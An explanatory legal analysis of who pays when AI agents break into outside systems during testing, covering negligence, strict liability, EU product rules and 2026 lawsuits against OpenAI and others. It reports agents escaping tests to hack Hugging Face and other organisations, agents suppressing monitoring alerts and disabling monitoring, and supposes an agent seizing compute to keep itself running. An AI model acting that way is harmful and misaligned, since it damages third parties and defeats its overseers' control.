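American courts could use several existing rules to decide who has to compensate victims. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) predicts that AI systems will trigger liability for negligence, defective products, abnormally dangerous activities, or an employer's liability for wrongs by employees, depending on the circumstances. Courts would have to extend the rule on employees to cover AI agents.

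### Negligence

A victim who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

Under California law, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property or person, according to a summary by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. A company that trains agents on hacking tasks could hardly deny that it should take some care to protect other people's computers.

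Courts are reluctant to make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents away. The California Supreme Court refused them compensation because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. A hacked company's losses are often financial too, such as investigators' fees and lost sales. The company could argue that the AI agent damaged its systems, or that a break-in has one direct victim while a gas leak can hurt a whole district's trade, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

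The parties will probably argue most about whether OpenAI was careless. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil thought Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably when it relaxed the models' safeguards. He was unsure this would succeed, because testing a less constrained model has benefits. But Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI disclosed in August the warnings its staff had received from May onwards. Hugging Face's lawyers could now focus on why the trials restarted so soon after the server failure, instead of on the safeguards.

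Courts often compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, which might help a laboratory whose rivals were making similar mistakes, but this isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios towed coal barges into a storm that weather broadcasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the appeals court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

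Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the standard of care as a formula. Under *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L). Anthropic's 141,006 test runs led to break-ins at three organisations. If each had lost A$400,000, like the health supplier in the invented example, the total loss would have been A$1.2 million, or about A$8.50 a run. Checking whether the test environment had an internet connection would have cost far less. Anthropic could reply that it didn't know the probability before its review, but any laboratory that has read the review can now do this calculation.

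To prove causation, the victim has to show that the careless act led to the loss. It isn't enough to show that the break-in wouldn't have happened without the test. If OpenAI's mistake was to restart the trials, the connection is direct. If the mistake was to switch off safeguards, Hugging Face would need evidence that the same models wouldn't have broken in with the safeguards on. Only OpenAI could easily run the models that way to find out, because one of them was never released.

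The victim must also show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, though not that anyone could have predicted the exact target. Every published incident makes this easier, as Ryan Calo has pointed out, and so do the companies' own warnings, which a victim's lawyer could quote in court. When Anthropic applied in October to sell shares to the public, it told investors that four of its models had hacked into other organisations' systems, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. In one case a model gained administrator access, changed settings and read a person's private information. Anthropic also warned that agents might break into systems before anyone could intervene effectively.

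A court can reduce the damages if the victim was careless too. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents sometimes got in by using exposed credentials they had found. If the invented health supplier had left a password on a public page and the court assigned it a quarter of the fault, its damages would fall from A$400,000 to A$300,000.

The supplier would otherwise have a reasonable claim against the California company, if a court applied California law and accepted that the losses were recoverable. If an outside tester had carelessly left the connection open, the supplier could also sue the tester. If both were liable, it could collect its whole financial loss from either one. But if the agent had escaped from a well-isolated, closely monitored test through a flaw that no careful company would have found, the claim would fail.

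### "The AI did it"

The California company could not defend itself by blaming the agent. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

California's law bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence, but they can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can argue that someone else shared the fault. The law also creates no new liability, so the victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the law as "narrow but targeted", which seems about right.

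The company's lawyer is allowed to tell the jury that no reasonable company could have predicted the attack, but not that the company isn't responsible because the agent chose to attack the supplier. She will presumably mention the agent's independence to show that the attack was unpredictable, and judges will have to decide how much she can say about it before she is making the forbidden defence.

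English courts would probably reach a similar result without a special statute. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers, judges and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its final legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement concerns harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it and find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

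The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer is liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that greater autonomy makes the developer's liability more likely. By contrast, an independent decision by another person often ends a defendant's responsibility. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the Taskforce's example of a knife manufacturer, which presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives but usually isn't liable for a stabbing, because the criminal made his own decision. The victim can sue the criminal, at least in theory, but when an AI system acts by itself, there may be no such person to sue.

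When a criminal misuses a model, its developer is in a similar position to a knife manufacturer. The Taskforce thinks the developer would seldom be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The circumstances would have to be more extreme for the developer of a general-purpose model to be liable. This reasoning would not have helped OpenAI in July, because OpenAI set the tasks itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that developers could also be liable for creating a "source of danger", a description that fits a hacking test better than an ordinary chatbot.

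The statement accepts that "liability gaps" may appear where a victim can't prove causation, the Law Gazette reports. Suppose agents from two careless laboratories entered the supplier's database in the same week, and the logs do not show which of them erased the files. If both contributed to a single loss, an English court could hold each laboratory liable for having "materially contributed" to it. If only one did the damage, the supplier might need what Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* calls the *Fairchild* exception, which lets a victim succeed by proving that a defendant materially increased the risk. The House of Lords created it in 2002 for workers who had inhaled asbestos at several jobs and could not prove which employer's dust had made them ill. Later judges have kept it narrow, so it might not help the supplier.

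If the supplier were in Manchester, it would have much the same negligence claim as in California, with the same doubt about whether it could recover a financial loss. If nobody was careless, the Taskforce says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", so the supplier would bear its own loss.

### Why an agent is not an employee

Under vicarious liability, a victim who proves that an employee committed a wrong connected to the job doesn't have to prove that the employer was also at fault. If this rule covered AI agents, victims would no longer have to find out what went wrong inside the laboratory.

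Vicarious liability doesn't currently cover what AI agents do, because somebody must have committed the original wrong. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce concluded that a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is themselves liable. Weil gives a similar reason for American law, under which AI systems are neither employees nor legal persons with duties in tort (the law of civil wrongs).

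Some lawyers think that treating the agent as a tool removes the gap in liability. The law firm Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, for the view that a program is an instrument of the person using it. The firm concludes that "if you use the tool, you own what the tool does". This is a good answer to a company that says its agent acted on its own, but it overstates the user's liability for accidents. A driver whose brakes fail without warning has also used a tool, and he normally doesn't have to pay unless he was careless.

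The firm also cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which the airline's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That is negligence, so the case doesn't help a victim who can't prove carelessness.

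English law goes further for some relationships by giving one party a duty that it can't pass on to anyone else. Hospitals have such a duty to treat patients safely, and employers have one to provide a safe system of work. The Taskforce thinks they would probably be liable if an AI system caused harm, even if they were not negligent in using it. A patient could rely on this if a hospital's agent ordered the wrong drug for her, but the health supplier couldn't, because it had no relationship with the company that tested the agent.

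Weil also considers what would happen if legislators gave AI systems duties in tort. He compares an agent to a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm by using too much force at the door, but not if he leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a test score, as OpenAI had told them to, so OpenAI would probably have to pay. It would probably not have to pay if an agent committed a wrong while pursuing an unintended goal it had acquired in training.

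The supplier would therefore recover its A$400,000 if the agent had entered the database to complete its test. If the agent had done so to get computing power to keep itself running, the company might escape liability, even though most people would find that agent more alarming.

### Strict liability

Weil's preferred solution in *Your AI Breaks It?* is to hold the developer liable regardless of fault (strict liability). Weil compares AI with a neighbour's pet tiger, whose owner is strictly liable for its bites, and with blasting that throws rubble at a passer-by. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in this category.

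Under this rule, the victim would have to prove that the agent caused the loss and that the loss came from the danger that justifies the rule. For example, someone bitten by a tiger doesn't have to prove that its owner was negligent, but someone who trips over the tiger's water bowl does.

Weil uses the example of the July break-in, in which the agents got out even though OpenAI had a written specification forbidding such conduct, had trained its models to follow it and had isolated the test. The warnings that OpenAI disclosed in August weaken the example, because a more careful response to them might have prevented the attack. Anthropic's incidents resulted from an ordinary misunderstanding about an internet connection. Neither case therefore shows that agents break out even when a laboratory has taken proper care. Strict liability would still spare the victims a long dispute about fault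 in which the defendant holds most of the evidence.

Judges may be unwilling to extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI. The current American Restatement limits this liability to physical harm, so it would not obviously cover a company that only lost money. In England, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) can make a landowner pay when something dangerous escapes from his land, but the House of Lords confirmed in 2003 that the rule protects interests in land, so an agent's escape from a server is unlikely to qualify.

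Legislators would probably have to make the change. Weil supports bills in Rhode Island and New York that would apply when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. If neither the user nor a company that had adapted the model intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would have to pay, however careful it had been. The health supplier would then have a good claim without examining OpenAI-style alerts and server logs, but it would still have to prove that the agent came from the California company.

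The usual objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. A developer would pay for the harm its models cause but receive only part of the benefit, since customers and the public get the rest. It might therefore abandon products or tests that do more good than harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability's main advantage is that it directly addresses what he considers the core policy problem of frontier AI, the risk that developers impose on other people. Relatedly, the economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule gives a company a reason to be careful each time it does something risky, but no reason to consider doing it less often. This limitation matters when a laboratory runs more than 100,000 tests.

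Open research is harder to protect from strict liability. A university group that publishes a model's parameters may earn nothing from it, can't recall it, and can't monitor how people use it. Under the principle behind the two bills, the group could still have to pay for a break-in that no user intended or carelessly caused. Legislators could exempt non-commercial publishers, but giving a dangerous model away doesn't make it safer, and the exemption would leave the victim to bear the loss.

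Critics can also argue that it is disproportionate to make a careful company pay for all the harm its agent causes. This objection is weaker here than against strict criminal liability, because an order to pay compensation is not a finding of guilt and the amount depends on the victim's loss. It seems stronger when a small developer's model causes a huge loss inside a product that a much richer company designed.

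Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung favour regulation and think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil disagrees, but admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his proposals are much more controversial than his account of existing law. He writes that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that legislators would adopt his ideas.

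### When the damages exceed the company's assets

A large laboratory could easily pay the health supplier A$400,000. If the agent had attacked a power grid instead, the damage could have exceeded the laboratory's total assets. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if the victim can win in court but can't collect the money. Limited assets also weaken a company's incentive to be careful, because a company worth A$1 billion loses no more from causing A$100 billion of damage than from causing A$1 billion.

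Compulsory insurance could cover some of the difference. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's plan, in which the required cover grows with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. Weil wants the requirement to begin by the time a company starts using a model internally, since the July agents escaped from a test, not a product. Insurers might also improve safety by refusing cover until someone has checked the test environment.

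But there may not be enough insurance to buy. Anthropic told investors in its October filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers can manage car accidents because they happen separately, but if thousands of customers use the same faulty AI model, their claims could all arrive in the same week.

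For risks that insurers can't cover, Weil proposes punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation to punish or deter the defendant. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore argues that a company that causes a smaller harm should also pay for having risked such a disaster, while victims can still sue and courts can still hear their claims.

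Suppose the test that caused the supplier's loss also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing A$100 billion. The expected cost of that disaster is A$10 million. Under a simple version of Weil's approach, the company would pay the supplier A$400,000 in compensation and A$10 million in punitive damages. A fuller calculation would add damages for equally risky tests that never led to a lawsuit.

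Nobody knows how to prove a figure like 1 in 10,000, and American law would also make such an award difficult to win. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 25 times the compensation. In 2007 it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case. Weil's proposal might survive that ruling because it concerns risk rather than past injuries, but companies would certainly challenge it. California also requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and doesn't allow insurance to cover them.

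Weil also recognises that companies might concentrate on preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings and lead to lawsuits, while doing little about the risk of catastrophe. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the ordinary harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Isolating a test better might meet this condition, but training a model to avoid well-known companies probably wouldn't.

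### Defective products

Product liability is also strict, but the victim has to prove that the product was defective. In the United States, it applies to commercial sellers whose defective products cause injury in foreseeable use. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against a chatbot company, according to Dickinson Wright. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors courts have not settled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else. The health supplier would first have difficulty showing that the California company was a commercial seller, because the company was testing its agent and may not have sold it to anyone.

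In the United Kingdom, the Taskforce expects the strict liability rules in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to apply mainly when AI is part of a physical product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing how those rules should apply to software.

The European Union has decided that software is a product. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires member states to apply new liability rules to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones until the EU corrected it in May 2026. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) confirms that the directive covers stand-alone software, online software services and AI systems, but exempts free and open-source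 software if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

The claimant has to prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the court must consider any ability to keep learning after launch. A claimant with a plausible case can ask for the company's evidence, and if the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although a member state may remove that defence in some circumstances.

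These rules would help with an opaque AI system, but many victims of an agent's break-in couldn't use them, because only natural persons (human beings) have a right to compensation, and only for certain losses.

| Loss after an agent's break-in | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A hospital's systems fail and a patient suffers an injury | Yes, as personal injury |
| The agent erases somebody's family photographs | Yes, as destruction of private data |
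| The agent copies somebody's medical records | Not by itself, because copying neither destroys nor corrupts them |
| The agent erases a self-employed designer's work files | No, because the data were for professional use |
| A company pays investigators and loses sales | No, because a company is not a natural person |

Hugging Face and the health supplier would both be in the last row. A person whose records the agent copied might still have a claim under data protection law, or under the directive if the episode caused them a medically recognised psychological injury.

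Even a private victim might have difficulty if the agent came from an internal test. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the directive defines both in terms of supply or use within the Union in the course of business. A research model that a company tested in California and never released may therefore fall outside the rules. The victim could argue that the company was using the agent in the Union once the agent was running on the rented server in Germany, but that argument would be hard to win if nobody had meant the agent to go there.

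Companies might have had a better chance of compensation under the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. Businesses as well as individuals could have used it. It would have covered fault-based claims for damage caused by any AI system's output, or by its failure to produce one, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive executive summary* explains. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hacked company in Europe must now rely on national negligence law, which the new product rules leave in place.

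### What contracts can change

In ordinary commercial use, the developer's contract with the business that runs its agent can make that business pay for accidents. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability within an AI supply chain.

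Suppose a delivery firm had rented the agent from the California company, and the agent had broken into the health supplier's database while planning a route. The supplier never signed the contract, so it could still sue both companies. If the developer had to pay, it might then demand the money from the delivery firm, depending on the terms. If the delivery firm had to pay, the words "solely responsible" would make it hard to recover anything from the developer. The delivery firm could end up paying for a fault in a model it could not inspect.

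Contracts can only partly protect an AI developer from liability. British law doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and for other losses the exclusion must be reasonable. Under the EU's product directive, a contract can't reduce what a company owes to the injured person. A customer's agreement to reimburse the developer is worth little if the customer goes bankrupt.

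Anthropic warned investors in the October filing that customers could bring claims even when they had configured, deployed or supervised the agent themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. The possible harms include bodily injury, property damage and the release of hazardous substances. Anthropic limits its liability in its terms, but it said those limits might not prove "enforceable or adequate". The warning isn't an admission that Anthropic would lose, because companies list many remote risks when they sell shares, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits.

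The Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, suggested in October that the developers or users who instruct an agent would be liable. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. Under negligence law, the user normally isn't. But a customer that has signed away its claims against the developer may still have to pay lawyers to prove it isn't liable, and pay for any damage the agent did to the customer's systems.

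## What have courts, regulators and legislators done so far?

As of mid-November 2026, no American court had decided whether a company is liable for a break-in by its AI agent. Congress had passed no law on the question, and no American prosecutor had announced charges over any of the incidents. Most of the activity was in civil law. Advocacy groups and the State of California had filed three lawsuits in San Francisco, mainly to change how AI companies develop and test their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating several of those companies, and two senators had proposed extending the federal hacking law to careless developers and operators of AI agents.

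### The first state inquiries

On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced that he had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His office accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" in the Hugging Face break-in in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states also demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was only testing it. This matters because consumer law fits a product on sale better than an internal test.

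Florida was already suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. On 28 September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", as quoted by Dickinson Wright. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled by 12 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

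### LASST v. OpenAI

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in came on 29 September from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit. LASST relies on section 502 of the California Penal Code, the state's main anti-hacking law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes three alleged violations:

- **Access.** The defendant knowingly and without permission enters a computer system or causes someone or something else to enter it. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the intruder took or damaged anything.
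- **Data.** The defendant knowingly enters a computer and takes, copies or uses data without permission.
- **Contaminants.** The defendant knowingly introduces a "computer contaminant", meaning instructions designed to alter, damage or transmit information without the owner's permission. A virus is the usual example. LASST presumably means the malicious dataset that, according to its complaint, the agents uploaded to make Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential information.

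This law suits the case better than the CFAA because it requires knowledge rather than intent, and its phrase "causes to be accessed" could cover a company that acts through software. But in California criminal law, acting knowingly means knowing the facts that make the act an offence. LASST's case therefore depends on someone at OpenAI having known that the agents were entering other people's computers without permission.

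In its lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Wilful blindness means strongly suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report and METR's independent one. LASST relies on the warning signs from May onwards and on OpenAI's decision to restart the trials, and says the agents had taken control of the internal server as early as 26 June.

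Those events might show recklessness, but they don't show that anyone suspected the agents were inside Hugging Face and chose not to look. LASST also quotes agents that described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", but, as under the CFAA, that isn't evidence of what a human knew. California bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously, but this doesn't remove the need to prove the offence.

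LASST's second argument doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. LASST brought the whole case under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was unlawful, LASST must prove that it broke another law, such as section 502, but it can show that a practice was unfair without proving that. Under one common test of unfairness, the judge weighs the harm a practice causes against the business's reasons for it. LASST says OpenAI disabled its agents' safeguards, set them tasks that they could not solve as intended, and left other people to bear the harm.

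The Unfair Competition Law also gives LASST a way to sue. Only an owner or lessee of the affected computers or data who has suffered a loss can sue directly under section 502, which in practice means Hugging Face. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that LASST says it knows of no agent that has hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face.

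A private plaintiff has standing (the right to bring the case) under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing officials and others on the break-in instead of working on other projects. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court excluded time spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it. LASST therefore has a reasonable case for standing, but OpenAI can argue that briefing people about dangerous technology is LASST's normal work, so no staff time was diverted.

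LASST is seeking an injunction rather than damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization, whether by itself or through its agents. If OpenAI's account of July is true, nobody at the company knew about the break-in at the time, so OpenAI could have obeyed such an order and the break-in would still have happened. The more useful part of the request is a ban on unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public, though a judge would have to make that specific enough to enforce.

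OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". According to Dickinson Wright, the company points in its defence to the technical report it published, its slower development and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards. These steps all came after the break-in, so they are weak evidence of what the company knew in July. They could still help OpenAI avoid an injunction, because judges usually want some sign that the harm will happen again before granting one.

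### The federal inquiries and the Senate hearing

Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC had confirmed by 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Federal law lets the agency act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that a company intended harm. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, explained at a panel in October that the lawyers are pursuing companies rather than their models.

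The agency can't bring criminal charges, though. Most known victims of agents' break-ins are organisations rather than consumers, so a case about consumers might be easier to build on a company's public claims about safety than on the break-ins themselves.

Also on 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said Altman had declined an invitation. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

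At this hearing, Paul Ohm compared OpenAI's agents to employees confessing to a crime, but he was more cautious about existing law. He told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws, which Congress wrote with human offenders in mind, and he recommended strict liability for AI developers. He also thought companies could already be held to account under the FTC's powers and ordinary state tort law.

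Two other witnesses focused on how to find out what agents do. Chris Painter, METR's president, said agents now work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor others. He wanted more public reporting of incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended that outside evaluators work inside the companies and that developers preserve agents' written reasoning. These proposals would help courts, because victims now depend largely on records that the defendant keeps.

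The senators disagreed on what to do next. Most Republicans on the subcommittee worried about falling behind China, while the Democrats wanted mandatory safety standards. At the White House a day earlier, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

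As of mid-November, there was still no public sign of an American criminal investigation into the break-ins. One may exist, because Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement in July and investigators often keep their work secret. Speakers at the October panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

### The lawsuit against five companies

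On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LASST is not a plaintiff, but Whitmer is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers. The claim again relies on the Unfair Competition Law. The plaintiffs cite the Australian and American incidents described earlier, as well as an agent's alleged attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library.

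The groups say the companies' business practices create a public nuisance. In California, a public nuisance is a harm to health, property or the comfortable enjoyment of life that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A private plaintiff can normally sue over one only if it has suffered a special injury of its own. By calling the nuisance an unfair business practice, the groups can try to base their right to sue on the resources they diverted from other work, as LASST does.

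Their evidence includes warnings from the companies' own leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The groups also argue that the risk will grow as companies use AI models to develop newer ones, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

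According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, the groups want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models until safety measures catch up. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

This is the most ambitious of the three lawsuits and probably the least likely to get what it asks for. Executives who say that AI could destroy humanity will find it hard to claim later that they saw no danger, but their statements are predictions about a technology and don't identify which practice a court should prohibit. A judge would also have to decide when safety measures had caught up. Californian courts sometimes refuse to decide unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy, and a request to freeze the work of five of the largest AI developers would give them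 an obvious reason to refuse.

### California v. OpenAI

Four days later, on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His case has a better chance than the coalition's because he can sue without having suffered a personal loss and he concentrates on one company's testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes his two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents into other people's systems. The second is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

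Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can be misleading if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. The precedent for public nuisance is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. The state had to show that the companies knew the paint was dangerous, but not that they meant to harm anyone.

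Bonta's allegations follow the same pattern. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI would struggle to deny knowing the models were dangerous, because the test was meant to measure how well they could hack.

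| Lawsuit | Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the company's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unlawful practice, by hacking under section 502 | Somebody knew of the unauthorised access, or was wilfully blind to it |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unfair practice | Nothing |
| Four groups v. five companies | Unfair competition, through a public nuisance | Probably knowledge of the danger |
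| California v. OpenAI | Public nuisance | Probably knowledge of the danger |
| California v. OpenAI | Misleading statements | Nothing, if they were likely to deceive the public |

OpenAI's best answer to the nuisance claim may be that a break-in at one company doesn't harm the public. Bonta therefore needs the other incidents to show wider harm. He called the Hugging Face break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", but that figure comes from the losses of control during testing that OpenAI reported. It would include an agent that moved through OpenAI's own network without harming anyone outside the company. The number of incidents that affected people outside OpenAI could matter more to the nuisance claim than the total.

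Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, before he sued, and the company said it would provide information about the incident and its response. The state now alleges that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It says OpenAI withheld the full list of incidents the company knew about. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to disclose internal records, including those that would show what its staff understood in May and June.

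The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and two OpenAI entities are named as defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, they would total about $88 million. The claim about misleading statements could lead to larger penalties, because courts may count each message to the public as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

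Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He is seeking an order that would require the company to monitor its agents and use secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). This order would address the July failures more directly than the one LASST wants.

OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also told reporters that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, but OpenAI's was larger, based on the published evidence. A company also can't normally escape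 liability just because the state hasn't sued its competitors.

OpenAI's openness about safety problems could also be used against it. Bonta cites its October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. No court had ruled on any of these allegations when he filed the case.

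### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, the bill would change how the CFAA treats intent and set different standards for operators and developers.

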